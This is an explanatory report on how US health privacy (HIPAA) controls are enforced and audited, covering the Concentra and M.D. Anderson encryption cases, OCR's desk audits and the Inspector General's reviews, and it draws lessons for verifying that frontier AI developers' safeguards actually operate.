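# What Healthcare Privacy Enforcement Teaches About Verifying That AI Controls Operate

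## How health privacy rules are enforced, and what it means for a control to operate

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main United States law on the privacy and security of patient records. It binds hospitals, doctors, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces it.

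Many of HIPAA's requirements are controls, which the law calls safeguards. These are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as encryption or restrictions on which nurses can open which records. For more than twenty years, OCR and other bodies have tried to find out whether such controls work. They have read policies, collected signed statements, investigated after breaches and, in a few cases, had technicians test the systems. Governments now face much the same problem when they want the companies training the most capable AI models to prove that their safeguards work, and health care has a long record of trying to solve it.

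### One control at three levels

Laptop encryption scrambles the data on a disk so that a thief without the key can't read it. A hospital group can have this control in three senses. It may have a policy that requires encryption on every laptop. It may have bought and installed the software. Or it may be able to show that every laptop that left the building last year had an encrypted disk on the day it left. If a laptop is stolen, the policy alone doesn't protect the patients whose records are on it, and neither does software installed on other laptops.

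Concentra Health Services, which ran a physical therapy center in Springfield, Missouri, shows how wide the gap can be between adopting a control and having it operate. Its project report of October 27, 2008 listed 434 of its 597 laptops (73 percent) as encrypted. On November 30, 2011, a thief took an unencrypted laptop from the Springfield center. Concentra did not complete a full inventory and begin encrypting all the remaining machines until June 22, 2012, nearly seven months after the theft and more than three and a half years after the report. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Resolution Agreement* with the company, signed in April 2014, gives these dates. Under the agreement, Concentra paid $1,725,220 without admitting liability. The company had the software, a project to roll it out and a count of the laptops left to encrypt, so it had already identified the problem that led to the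 breach.

Auditors judge a control's design separately from its operation. A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its purpose when people operate it as described. Encrypting every laptop easily passes that test. A control has operating effectiveness if it worked as designed, whenever it was needed, throughout a stated period. Federal auditors add a step between the two, called implementation. *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, guidance from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, counts a control as implemented once it exists and is in use. Its example of a failure is an agency that has a policy on estimating costs but never tells the offices that are supposed to follow it. To judge operating effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the agency applied the control at the relevant times in the period, how consistently,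 and who or what applied it.

Evidence can show that a control operated between two dates, but not that it operates in general, and it has to come from that period. It also has to come from times when the control was needed, so a laptop that sat encrypted in a cupboard all year adds very little.

Private auditors make the same distinction in SOC 2 reports. A SOC 2 report is an independent accounting firm's report on a company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over matters such as confidentiality and availability. Customers usually ask software companies and data centers for one before they buy, according to *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026). A Type 1 report describes the controls as of a specified date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). According to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a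 Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, Type 1 auditors examine design and implementation, and Type 2 auditors also test operating effectiveness by random sampling across the period. To check laptop encryption, a Type 1 auditor might look at the policy and the software settings on June 30. A Type 2 auditor would list every laptop the company issued over the year, pick some at random, and ask for the record that each had an encrypted disk when it was issued.

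Sampling reliably finds common failures but often misses rare ones. Suppose an auditor draws 25 laptops at random from 597. If 163 of the 597 lack encryption, as at Concentra in 2008, the chance that all 25 are encrypted is about 1 in 3,500. If only six lack it, the sample misses all six about 77 percent of the time, yet the theft of a single unencrypted laptop can expose patient records. A clean Type 2 report is therefore strong evidence against widespread neglect but rather weak evidence that there were no exceptions. For a control like encryption, a company can avoid this problem by having every machine report its own status, so that all of them are checked. Other controls, such as a manager's review of who opened which records, are harder to check that way.

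The same vocabulary applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A control there might be a filter that reads a model's answers and blocks instructions for making a biological weapon. It might be a limit on which employees can copy the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model without the filter. It might also be monitoring of a model that acts on its own inside computer systems, with alarms that reach a person who can stop it. Developers describe many such measures in a safety framework, their published commitments on testing for severe risks and on the controls they will apply. A framework is roughly equivalent to the laptop policy. To show operating effectiveness, a developer would need evidence that, for example, the filter ran from January to June on every route by which customers reached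 the model, including any routes its engineers had forgotten.

### Whom HIPAA binds and what it requires

HIPAA applies to covered entities and their business associates. Covered entities are health plans, health care clearinghouses (intermediaries that convert billing data into standard formats) and health care providers that send health information electronically for transactions such as billing an insurer. A doctor who never billed electronically would not be covered. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024 defines business associates as outside persons or firms that create, receive, maintain or transmit patient data on a covered entity's behalf. Subcontractors that handle this data for a business associate also count, so the duty extends down the chain of suppliers.

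HHS has issued three main rules under the law. The Privacy Rule limits how these organizations may use and disclose patient information, and gives patients rights over it. The Security Rule covers only electronic patient data and requires safeguards for its confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Breach Notification Rule requires a covered entity that discovers a breach to tell the people affected, HHS and, in some cases, the media. A business associate that discovers a breach must tell the covered entity it works for.

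The Security Rule has three kinds of safeguards. Administrative safeguards are the policies, procedures and management actions an organization uses to choose its security measures and direct its staff. They include a required risk analysis, which assesses threats to electronic patient data, and required risk management, which reduces those risks to a reasonable level. Physical safeguards, such as locks and rules for discarding old drives, protect buildings and equipment. Technical safeguards, such as access limits, activity logs and encryption, work inside computer systems. One failure can breach more than one kind. OCR's case against Concentra cited a technical safeguard because laptops lacked encryption, and an administrative one because the company had found the risk but had not reduced it.

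The Security Rule supplements its general standards with more detailed instructions, called implementation specifications, each labeled "required" or "addressable". An organization must carry out the required ones. For an addressable one, HHS explains, the organization must decide whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its setting, given its risk analysis, existing security and the cost. If it is, the organization must adopt it. If not, the organization must adopt an equivalent alternative if a reasonable one exists, and otherwise may adopt neither. It must document the decision and its reasons.

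*Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?*, from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), confirms that encryption is addressable. A clinic without encryption may therefore be in compliance if it adequately documents why, and an investigator must then judge that document. OCR faulted Concentra for failing either to fix its lack of encryption or to document why encryption was unreasonable and put an equivalent in place. HHS has proposed a rewrite of the Security Rule that would end the distinction between addressable and required safeguards, which Linford & Co's *HIPAA Security Rule Requirements* ranks as the most significant change in the proposal.

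The rules arrived over a decade and a half:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 21, 1996 | HIPAA becomes law |
| April 14, 2003 | Most covered entities must comply with the Privacy Rule |
| April 20, 2005 | Most covered entities must comply with the Security Rule |
| February 17, 2009 | The HITECH Act, a law to promote electronic health records, extends HIPAA's rules and penalties to business associates and orders periodic audits |
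| July 27, 2009 | OCR takes over enforcement of the Security Rule |
| September 23, 2009 | The Breach Notification Rule begins to apply |
| January 25, 2013 | HHS publishes the rule that makes business associates directly liable |
| September 23, 2013 | Business associates must comply |

OCR had enforced the Privacy Rule from the start, but according to HHS, it gained authority to enforce the Security Rule only in 2009, four years after hospitals had to comply with it. The vendors that store and process much of the data were not directly liable until 2013.

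### From complaint to penalty

*The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, a 2024 report by HHS's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes the enforcement process step by step in Appendix B. A case usually starts with a written complaint or an organization's report of its own breach. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) opens a compliance review, its term for an inquiry that does not begin with a complaint, for every reported breach affecting 500 or more people and for some smaller ones. Press coverage, referrals from other agencies or a pattern across several complaints can also prompt a review. So can an audit that finds a serious problem, though OCR has rarely opened a review for that reason.

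OCR then screens the complaints. People must normally file within 180 days of learning of the problem. The complaint must concern an organization that HIPAA binds and describe conduct that would break the rules if it happened. OCR refers possible crimes to the Department of Justice and may still pursue the civil case itself.

OCR closes many of the complaints that pass its initial review by giving the organization technical assistance, which is advice on what the rules require and how to meet them. It usually does this instead of investigating, though an investigation can also end this way. Technical assistance takes few resources and may well fix a simple misunderstanding, such as a clinic not knowing it had to hand over a patient's file. But it gives OCR little evidence of whether any control worked before or after the advice.

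In an investigation, OCR can interview people, take witness statements, request data from the organization and visit the site. The law requires organizations to cooperate, and OCR can issue subpoenas, though it issued none in 2024. The usual methods listed in the Inspector General's appendix do not include technical testing of an organization's systems. OCR learns about a control mainly from documents and people's accounts of it.

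OCR closes the case if the evidence does not support a violation. Otherwise, it generally first gives the organization a chance to comply voluntarily by taking corrective action and sending OCR documentation and other evidence that it has done so. Most cases of noncompliance end at this stage, with no payment.

A settlement is the next step up in severity. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) seeks one where it sees signs of willful neglect, or where the nature and scope of the failure call for more than a promise to improve. OCR tells the organization it is prepared to impose a penalty and offers to negotiate instead. The resulting resolution agreement requires a payment, which OCR describes as a reduced percentage of the possible penalty, and usually a corrective action plan with one to three years of monitoring.

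The last step is the civil money penalty, a fine that OCR imposes when the two sides cannot agree or when an organization breaks its settlement. OCR sends a notice of proposed determination, and the organization then has 90 days to request a hearing before the Departmental Appeals Board, a tribunal within HHS that decides whether the evidence supports the penalty. If the organization doesn't request a hearing in time, OCR makes the penalty final.

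### The size of the penalties

Penalties fall into four tiers, based on what the organization knew and what it did about it. The amounts below come from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment*, published on January 28, 2026.

| State of mind | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Yearly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |
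| Reasonable cause, without willful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |
| Willful neglect, still uncorrected after 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

HHS labels these the 2025 amounts, but they remain in force. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026), the White House budget director, told federal agencies in April to keep them because a government shutdown had stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the yearly adjustment. The caps in the table are also higher than the ones OCR applies in practice. In 2019, OCR announced lower yearly caps for the three less serious tiers while a hospital was contesting its penalty in court.

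A continuing violation counts once for each day it lasts, so its duration usually matters more than the penalty per violation. At the fourth tier's minimum penalty, an organization reaches the yearly cap in 30 days, and further violations of the same requirement that year add nothing to what it owes.

The tiers also don't measure harm. An organization that loses a million records through a flaw it could not have known about is in the lowest tier, while one that learned of a weakness and left it alone is in the highest, even if few patients were harmed. The 30-day limit that separates the top two tiers starts on the day the organization knew, or should have known, of the violation. An internal report like Concentra's from 2008 can therefore both help an organization comply and count against it, because the Security Rule requires organizations to look for their weaknesses, and a written finding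 is also evidence of what the organization knew.

### What OCR has done since 2003

The latest cumulative figures from HHS cover April 2003 to October 31, 2024. In that time, OCR received more than 374,321 complaints, opened more than 1,193 compliance reviews, and closed 370,578 cases.

| How the case ended | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not eligible for enforcement | 255,953 | 69% |
| Early technical assistance, no investigation | 67,873 | 18% |
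| Investigation found no violation | 15,561 | 4% |
| Investigation led to changes, corrective action or technical assistance | 31,191 | 8% |

OCR investigated about one in eight closed cases. When it investigated, it found something to correct twice as often as it found nothing wrong. Only 152 cases, about one in 200 of the cases in the last row, ended in a settlement or a civil money penalty. These totaled $144,878,972, an average of roughly $950,000 per case. OCR also made 2,419 referrals to the Department of Justice.

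In 2024, OCR resolved 28,228 complaints, 1,370 of them after an investigation, and nine of the complaints ended in a payment. It also completed 797 compliance reviews, 13 of which ended in a payment. The 22 payments totaled $9,944,612. A compliance review was about fifty times as likely to end in a payment as a complaint was, and more than twice as likely as a complaint that OCR investigated. Since every large breach leads to a compliance review, the organizations that pay tend to be ones whose controls have already failed publicly. OCR started no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money.

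Staffing explains part of this pattern. In its reply to the HHS Office of Inspector General, OCR reported that between fiscal years 2010 and 2023, annual civil rights and HIPAA complaints rose from 11,426 to 46,401, while its investigators fell from 130 to 91. Reports of large breaches rose from 2 to 721. With so few investigators for that many cases, OCR will spend most of its investigating time on breaches that have already happened. The pattern has continued. On April 23, 2026, HHS (2026) announced four more settlements under the Security Rule, each following a ransomware attack. The four breaches affected more than 427,000 people.

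## The federal audit program from 2011 to the present

Complaints and breach reports direct OCR to organizations where something has already gone wrong. The HITECH Act also requires periodic audits, which can reach other organizations because OCR can begin them without a complaint or breach. Since 2011, OCR has announced audits of 372 organizations in three rounds.

### Three rounds

OCR audited 115 covered entities in the pilot round of 2011 and 2012. *OCR's Third Phase of HIPAA Compliance Audits Underway*, in the trade publication The HIPAA Journal, lists 61 health care providers, 47 health plans and 7 clearinghouses. Auditors visited each organization and reviewed its compliance broadly, covering both its documents and how it put them into practice. They found recurring problems with risk analysis and risk management.

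The next round, in 2016 and 2017, covered more organizations but examined far less at each. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates. All were desk audits, in which auditors read documents the organizations sent in and did not visit them or test their systems. OCR had also planned a smaller number of comprehensive site visits, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found that it had completed only the desk audits as of June 2024. Most public information about this round comes from OCR's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), which appeared about three years after the last audit.

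The latest round is smaller again. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) says on its web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program* that it has begun its 2024-2025 audits of 50 covered entities and business associates, focusing on the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. According to The HIPAA Journal, OCR deputy director Tim Noonan said the round began in December 2024, but OCR told Congress that it initiated no audits that year. Perhaps OCR launched the round in December and opened the individual audits only in 2025.

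OCR promised to publish an industry report once the audits are complete. It has not published one, and in May 2026 its audit page still had the same text as in December 2024. OCR took three years to publish its report after the previous round, so this doesn't mean it has abandoned the audits. For now, the ratings from 2016 and 2017 are still the latest published results.

### One desk audit, step by step

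OCR first sorted covered entities into pools by type, size, location and other traits, and a computer program drew names at random from each pool. OCR then checked whether any of the entities drawn had a conflict of interest with the contractor helping to run the audits or was already under investigation. Of the 166 selected, 150 were health care providers, including 83 practitioners, 27 pharmacies and 25 hospitals. OCR asked all 166 to list their business associates, combined the lists, and drew 41 of the business associates at random.

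Unlike the rest of OCR's work, these audits select organizations at random. Investigations prompted by a breach or a complaint can't show how common a weakness is among other organizations. The audits can give a rough idea, but OCR sampled each category separately, so the percentages describe the sample better than they describe American health care as a whole.

OCR also assigned covered entities at random to one of two audits. It audited 103 of them on five privacy and breach notification requirements, and the other 63 on two Security Rule requirements, risk analysis and risk management. It audited business associates on the same two Security Rule requirements and on their duty to notify clients of breaches.

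A selected organization received two emails. One was a notification letter with instructions, a timeline and a link to a secure portal. The other listed the documents OCR wanted and gave details of an opening meeting. The organization had ten business days to upload everything. In an audit of risk analysis, it had to send:

- its current and earlier risk analyses, with their results;
- its policies and procedures for doing them;
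- evidence that it followed the procedures, that the responsible staff could get at the documents, and that someone reviewed and updated them.

Auditors compared the files with OCR's audit protocol, a public checklist of 180 numbered elements. Each element lists a requirement, the question the auditor should ask, and the documents that should contain the answer. OCR then sent draft findings to the organization, which could comment or describe fixes it had made or planned. OCR considered any response before issuing a final report with a rating for each requirement.

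| Rating | What OCR meant by it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The organization complies with the goals and objectives of the requirement |
| 2 | It substantially meets the criteria, with appropriate policies and adequate evidence that it carries them out |
| 3 | It has tried, but does too little or misunderstands the requirement |
| 4 | It has made negligible efforts, such as copying its policies from a trade association's template |
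| 5 | It gave OCR no evidence of a serious attempt |

OCR treated a 1 or a 2 as a good result. An organization with a 3, 4 or 5 had something to fix.

### What the ratings were

These results are for covered entities. The last column counts every organization audited, including the few to which a requirement did not apply, such as those with no breaches to report.

| Requirement | Audited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Not applicable | Rated 1 or 2 |
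|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice online | 103 | 59 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 73% |
| Notify patients of a breach in time | 103 | 67 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 71% |
| Include required content in the privacy notice | 103 | 2 | 34 | 40 | 11 | 16 | 0 | 35% |
| Include required content in breach notices | 103 | 14 | 15 | 24 | 38 | 7 | 5 | 28% |
| Risk analysis | 63 | 0 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 0 | 14% |
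| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 1 | 10 | 27 | 54 | 11 | 0 | 11% |
| Risk management | 63 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 28 | 16 | 0 | 6% |

Of 103 organizations, 73 earned a rating of 1 or 2 for timely breach notice, and 11 did for patient access. Among the 63 organizations audited on security, none earned a 1 for risk analysis and only nine earned a 2. Four earned a 1 or 2 for risk management, while 16, a quarter of the group, gave no evidence of a serious attempt at it.

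Business associates did slightly better on security. Seven of 41 (17 percent) earned a 1 or a 2 for risk analysis, and five (12 percent) did for risk management. With groups this small, the difference from covered entities could easily be chance. The evidence that most covered entities lacked an adequate risk analysis is much stronger. If the 63 audited were a simple random sample, their nine good ratings would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 8 to 25 percent.

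### What the auditors could and couldn't learn from documents

For a few requirements, OCR came close to testing whether controls operated. Auditors could check the online notice by visiting its web address. Organizations whose links led to an error message received a 4 or a 5. OCR checked whether breach notices went out on time by requesting records of five breaches, each affecting fewer than 500 people, and comparing the date of discovery with the date of the notice. The law allows at most 60 days between the two.

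Patient access also had a deadline, 30 days, so auditors could have checked it in the same way if the records had existed. (*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HHS has since cut the deadline to 15 days in a final rule.) The only organization rated 1 sent a list of five requests from 2015, with the request forms and screenshots. It had met every request within 30 days, and most within one day. Dated cases from a stated period, measured against a fixed limit, are the right kind of evidence for operating effectiveness. But five cases are very few, and an organization that chose its five fastest would look just as good.

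Most of the others had no such evidence. Many told OCR that no patient had ever asked for a record, which OCR doubted, since patients often ask for lab results or a copy of a bill. One organization recorded no dates for a request or its reply. Many told patients that the limit for replying was 60 days. Some of these failures would have harmed patients directly, and OCR later started a separate enforcement campaign on patients' access to their records. But a clinic that hands over every file the same day and logs nothing would also rate badly, so a low rating doesn't show whether a control failed or worked without being recorded.

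The auditors assessed risk analysis entirely from documents, some of which had little to do with it. Organizations sent a description of a patient's prescription coverage, a document on pharmacy fraud, and a sign-off page for a code of conduct. Providers commonly sent records of an outside security firm's work but no risk analysis. Others sent a template manual they had not adapted to their organization. Some assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole Security Rule.

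Reported confusion about what to send could explain only a minority of the low ratings on risk analysis. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) audited 104 organizations on risk analysis, including business associates, and gave 88 of them low ratings of 3, 4 or 5. Fifty-six of the 104 replied to the draft findings, and 20 of those wrote that they had misread the law or the request and had sent too little or nothing. Even if all 20 had an excellent risk analysis that OCR never saw, 68 of the 104 organizations, about two-thirds, would still have fallen short.

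The opposite error is harder to bound. Auditors could judge whether a risk analysis was thorough on its own terms, but they had no independent view of the network it described. If a hospital's analysis left out a forgotten server, the auditors would probably not find out. They also could not confirm that laptops listed as encrypted really were.

The documents did show that some controls existed only as plans. OCR found that some organizations had included encryption in their risk management plans but had not implemented it, or had taken unreasonably long to do so. This was also Concentra's failure, and OCR could see it in the organizations' own records. One organization had an appropriate risk management plan in 2013 and had not updated it since. OCR could spot such lapses because it asked for documents from several dates. These documents could also show improvement. A small provider sent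 an inadequate risk analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a detailed one from 2015, which is fair evidence that its practice improved over those five years.

Reports of no breaches were also difficult to interpret. Thirty-two of the 41 business associates told OCR that they had never had a breach of patient data, but many business associates also said they hadn't known they had to report breaches. Some of the 32 may therefore be firms that would not have recognized a breach.

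### The Inspector General's reviews

The HHS Office of Inspector General has criticized the audit program since its early years. Its 2013 report, *The Office for Civil Rights Did Not Meet All Federal Requirements*, found that OCR had not assessed risks, set priorities or put controls in place for the audits that the HITECH Act requires. OCR also had some of the faults it looks for in hospitals. Its investigation files lacked required documents supporting key decisions, and the computer systems that held them did not fully comply with federal cybersecurity rules. OCR generally agreed with the recommendations, but said that Congress had appropriated no money for a permanent audit program and that the pilot's funding was no longer available.

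Two years later, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OCR Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Covered Entities' Compliance* repeated the office's advice to set up a permanent program. For that review, the office also surveyed providers paid under Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, and read documents they supplied. Twenty-seven percent of the providers did not address at least one of the five privacy standards it had selected. Soon afterward, OCR's auditors read more closely and against different criteria, and found that 89 percent of the organizations they audited fell short on patients' access to their records alone. A failure rate from a document review depends heavily on how much the reviewer asks for.

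The fullest assessment came in November 2024, when the HHS Office of Inspector General reported on how OCR had run its audit program from 2016 through 2020. Its staff read 30 of the 207 final audit reports, along with the drafts and the organizations' responses. They also interviewed OCR managers and reviewed OCR's procedures and its contracts with the firms that supplied audit services. All 30 reports concerned hospitals and health systems, so this part of the work did not cover the small practices that made up half of the audited covered entities.

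The review credited OCR with meeting its legal duty, because the HITECH Act requires periodic audits without specifying their depth. It then found fault with nearly everything about their design:

- **Scope.** OCR checked 8 of the 180 elements in its own protocol. Two came from the administrative safeguards of the Security Rule and none from the physical or technical ones, so no element dealt directly with matters such as access limits or encryption.
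- **Follow-up.** OCR did not require organizations to fix what the auditors found, or confirm whether they had.
- **Escalation.** OCR had no written rule for when a bad audit should lead to a compliance review. It identified more than 70 organizations with serious problems and opened three reviews, one under the Security Rule and two under the privacy and breach rules.
- **Frequency.** OCR had not set down how often it would audit, and it had done no audits since 2017.

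No single audit covered all eight elements. A hospital in the security group was audited on two of the protocol's 180 elements, or about 1 percent. OCR chose those two, risk analysis and risk management, because its pilot audits and its investigations had both found them to be weak. Auditing a known weakness shows how widespread it is, but it is unlikely to uncover weaknesses nobody has looked for, and finding those was one of OCR's stated aims for the audits.

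The most informative figure is probably the number of follow-up reviews, which was three. If those three were typical of the 70 or so serious cases, an organization that received the worst possible rating had roughly a 4 percent chance, or less, of hearing from an investigator as a result. Organizations also did not have to respond to the draft findings, and 48 of the 104 audited on risk analysis did not.

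The review assessed how OCR designed and managed the program but did not test the security of any audited hospital, before or after its audit. Its summary states that OCR's oversight was not effective at improving cybersecurity protections, while its findings state that the oversight "likely was not effective". The evidence supports only the more cautious wording. The review showed that OCR neither required repairs nor kept track of them, and inferred from this that the audits probably led to few repairs. Some hospitals may well have fixed every problem listed in their audit reports.

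### OCR's defense

OCR's director, Melanie Fontes Rainer, replied in August 2024 and accepted three of the four recommendations. She said OCR would extend its audits to some physical and technical safeguards if it had the funds, write criteria for opening a compliance review, and find ways to measure whether audits work. She rejected the recommendation that OCR set standards for getting deficiencies corrected on time.

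Limited resources were part of the reason. OCR wrote that it lacked the staff and funds to negotiate a corrective action plan or pursue a penalty against every audited organization with a deficiency, and that trying would take investigators away from complaints and breaches. In fiscal year 2022 it was down to 60 investigators while complaints reached a record 51,779, or about 860 per investigator. These limits are a strong argument against 70 full enforcement cases, but a weaker one against asking for a dated letter describing each repair and doing a few spot checks, which would cost much less.

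OCR also argued that it had designed the audits to be voluntary, as a way to review willing participants and give them technical assistance separately from enforcement. It said fewer organizations would agree to take part if a bad result could lead to a penalty. This argument has some merit, because auditors depend on organizations to hand over honest documents. But the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) pointed out that OCR had itself chosen to make participation voluntary. In OIG's view, the main goal was to ensure compliance, as the HITECH Act also states. If organizations could decline, those with the most to hide had the most reason to do so, and actual compliance may be worse than the ratings in the table above.

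OCR and the Inspector General disagreed most sharply about OCR's legal power. OCR maintained that it cannot force an organization to repair a control, because the organization may pay a civil money penalty instead of accepting a corrective action plan, and paying does not oblige it to fix the problem. OCR had asked Congress for authority to seek injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The Inspector General answered that an organization that pays a penalty must still comply with the HIPAA rules and therefore fix the problem. It urged OCR to warn future auditees that uncorrected findings could lead to compliance reviews and penalties.

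Both describe the law correctly. A penalized organization must still comply, but OCR cannot directly order it to and can only threaten further penalties. Those can accrue daily, and a written audit finding would make it hard for the organization to claim it didn't know about a violation. OCR therefore had some leverage over the organizations it rated worst but mostly did not use it.

The dispute ended without a change on timely correction. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Recommendations Tracker* lists that recommendation as closed and unimplemented on July 15, 2026. Eight days later the office closed the other three as implemented, including the one on physical and technical safeguards. An audit program with a wider scope and written criteria for escalation would improve on the 2016 audits. But until OCR publishes results from the 2024-2025 round, outsiders can't see how auditors examine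 a technical safeguard or what they find.

### Whether the audits changed anything

GAO, the congressional auditor, published *Electronic Health Information* in 2016, while the desk audits were under way. It reported that breaches had involved more than 113 million records the year before. Among other things, GAO recommended that HHS set up metrics for judging how effective its audit program was. HHS generally agreed.

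In February and June 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) published Federal Register notices about a survey of the organizations it audited in 2016 and 2017. The survey has 41 questions about what each organization did after the audit to comply, whether the audit helped, how useful OCR's guidance was, and how much work the audit caused. Organizations have 60 days to respond, and OCR has promised not to use their responses in enforcement. It has published no results.

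Even a good response rate would leave the main question largely open. By 2024 the audits were seven or eight years old, and many of the staff who handled them had probably left. A compliance officer who remembers the audit as useful may be right, but cannot know what the organization would have done without it. The survey also relies on organizations' own accounts, the kind of evidence that held up poorly when auditors asked for supporting documents.

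Evidence about the sector as a whole is not encouraging. Auditors found weak risk analysis and risk management in the pilot and again in 2016 and 2017. The HHS Office for Civil Rights listed both again as requirements needing improvement in its 2024 breach investigations, and it has since started an enforcement initiative on risk analysis. The comparison is loose because the 2024 investigations covered organizations that had breaches, while the audits covered randomly selected ones. It also can't isolate the effect of the audits, which reached only a few hundred organizations.

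OCR could have run a much better test. It had randomly assigned 63 covered entities to the security audit and 103 to the privacy audit, so the two groups should have started out about equally bad at risk analysis. If OCR had asked all 166 for their latest risk analysis two years later, clearly better analyses from the 63 would have been good evidence that auditing a control makes organizations improve it. Groups of this size are large enough to detect a difference between, say, 14 and 35 percent earning good ratings. The follow-up would have required only another request for documents, without site visits or new legal powers.

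## The M.D. Anderson ruling and the proposed rewrite of the Security Rule

OCR's desk auditors marked organizations down for planning to encrypt their machines but not doing it. In January 2021, a federal appeals court read the Security Rule much more narrowly. It threw out a $4,348,000 penalty against the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which had lost patient data on three unencrypted devices even though its own policies had called for encryption since 2006. HHS has since proposed a rewrite of the rule that would, among many other changes, reverse that reading.

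### The hospital's encryption project

M.D. Anderson reported to OCR the loss of three devices holding data on 34,883 people in all, according to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center* (2019). On April 30, 2012, someone stole a laptop with data on 29,021 people from a physician's home. Around July 13, a summer intern lost a USB drive with data on 2,264 people, possibly on a staff shuttle bus. Her supervisor had let her take it home, against hospital policy. In late November or early December 2013, a visiting researcher left her own USB drive, with data on 3,598 people, on her desk and could not find it later. The hospital never recovered any of the devices.

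OCR proposed the penalty in 2017, and the hospital contested it before an administrative law judge at HHS. The judge's decision, *Director of the Office for Civil Rights v. MD Anderson Cancer Center* (HHS Departmental Appeals Board, 2018), traces the encryption project through the hospital's own documents. The hospital rated mobile media a high risk in 2007 and announced in 2008 that it would encrypt its laptops and desktops. In 2009 it put laptop encryption on hold for lack of money. It had not encrypted any of the several thousand laptops it controlled. Its director of information security proposed a restart in 2010, but the work had not begun by August 2011.

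The hospital began mass encryption in May 2012, the month after the laptop theft. That September, two months after the intern lost her USB drive, it bought encrypted IronKey drives. In November 2013, more than 4,400 of its computers still lacked encryption. Concentra, by comparison, had encrypted most of its laptops by 2008.

M.D. Anderson argued that the rule didn't require it to encrypt its devices. The judge agreed that the regulations required no particular technology. But he wrote that because the hospital had chosen encryption to protect portable data, it was "obligated to make it work". A panel of the HHS Departmental Appeals Board upheld the decision in February 2019. The hospital then took the case to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

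### What counts as "a mechanism"

The encryption specification tells a covered entity to "[i]mplement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt electronic protected health information". In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, Oldham (2021) found for a unanimous three-judge panel that the hospital plainly had one. Its agreement with employees required them to encrypt confidential data on portable devices, and the hospital had given them IronKeys and taught them how to use the devices. It could also encrypt emails and individual files in its clinical software.

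Nobody disputed that the three lost devices were unencrypted. To Oldham, this meant only that three employees had failed to follow the hospital's encryption mechanism, or that the hospital had not enforced it rigorously enough. The hospital still had a mechanism. He wrote that the regulation did not "say anything about how effective a mechanism must be", or about how universally an organization must enforce it.

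He illustrated this with an imaginary organization that has a million USB drives and pays millions of dollars for military-grade encryption. A factory worker accidentally leaves three drives unencrypted, and a thief steals them. He argued that on HHS's theory the organization has broken the rule, because the three drives show it could have done more. HHS replied that M.D. Anderson was nothing like this organization. Oldham answered that the rule had no exception for heroic effort, and that an organization either complies by creating a mechanism or is liable for any device left unencrypted. If HHS wanted to regulate how hard an organization must try, he wrote, it could propose such a rule.

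In an auditor's terms, Oldham read the specification as a duty to put a control in place but not to keep it operating. He also required little for a control to count as in place. In April 2012 the hospital was not yet systematically encrypting its laptops, which falls short of GAO's test for implementation.

### The other three grounds

OCR had also charged the hospital with unlawfully disclosing patient data. HHS's judge had reasoned that an organization "releases" data whenever it loses control of it. Oldham rejected this reading because the regulation defines disclosure with verbs such as release, transfer and divulge, which describe an organization's own acts and so don't cover a theft. The definition also requires that someone outside the organization receive the information, and HHS conceded that it could not show this. An accidental disclosure, such as an email to the wrong John Doe,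 could still count. But a missing USB drive leaves no trace of who has read it, so this part of the ruling makes a disclosure charge very hard to prove in the cases where encryption would have helped.

The next ground was unequal treatment. M.D. Anderson pointed to Cedars-Sinai, where a burglar had taken an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients and HHS had imposed no penalty. HHS's judge had refused to compare the two cases because the regulations didn't require it. HHS told the court that it evaluates each case on its own facts. Oldham agreed that it must, but held that it also had to explain why it treated similar cases differently, which it had not done. This ground may be the most awkward for OCR in practice, because OCR collects money in so few cases that almost any organization it fines can find a similar one that paid nothing.

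The last ground was the size of the penalty. HHS had placed the hospital in the "reasonable cause" tier, the second of four, and applied a yearly cap of $1.5 million for each requirement, but the statute set that tier's cap at $100,000. Two months after the Appeals Board's decision, HHS published the notice lowering its caps, and after M.D. Anderson went to court, HHS conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000. That figure comes from applying the $100,000 cap to OCR's rates, which were $2,000 a day for missing encryption from March 24, 2011 to January 25, 2013, and $1,000 for each person whose data was on a lost device.

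| Requirement and year | Before any cap | As HHS imposed it | With the $100,000 cap |
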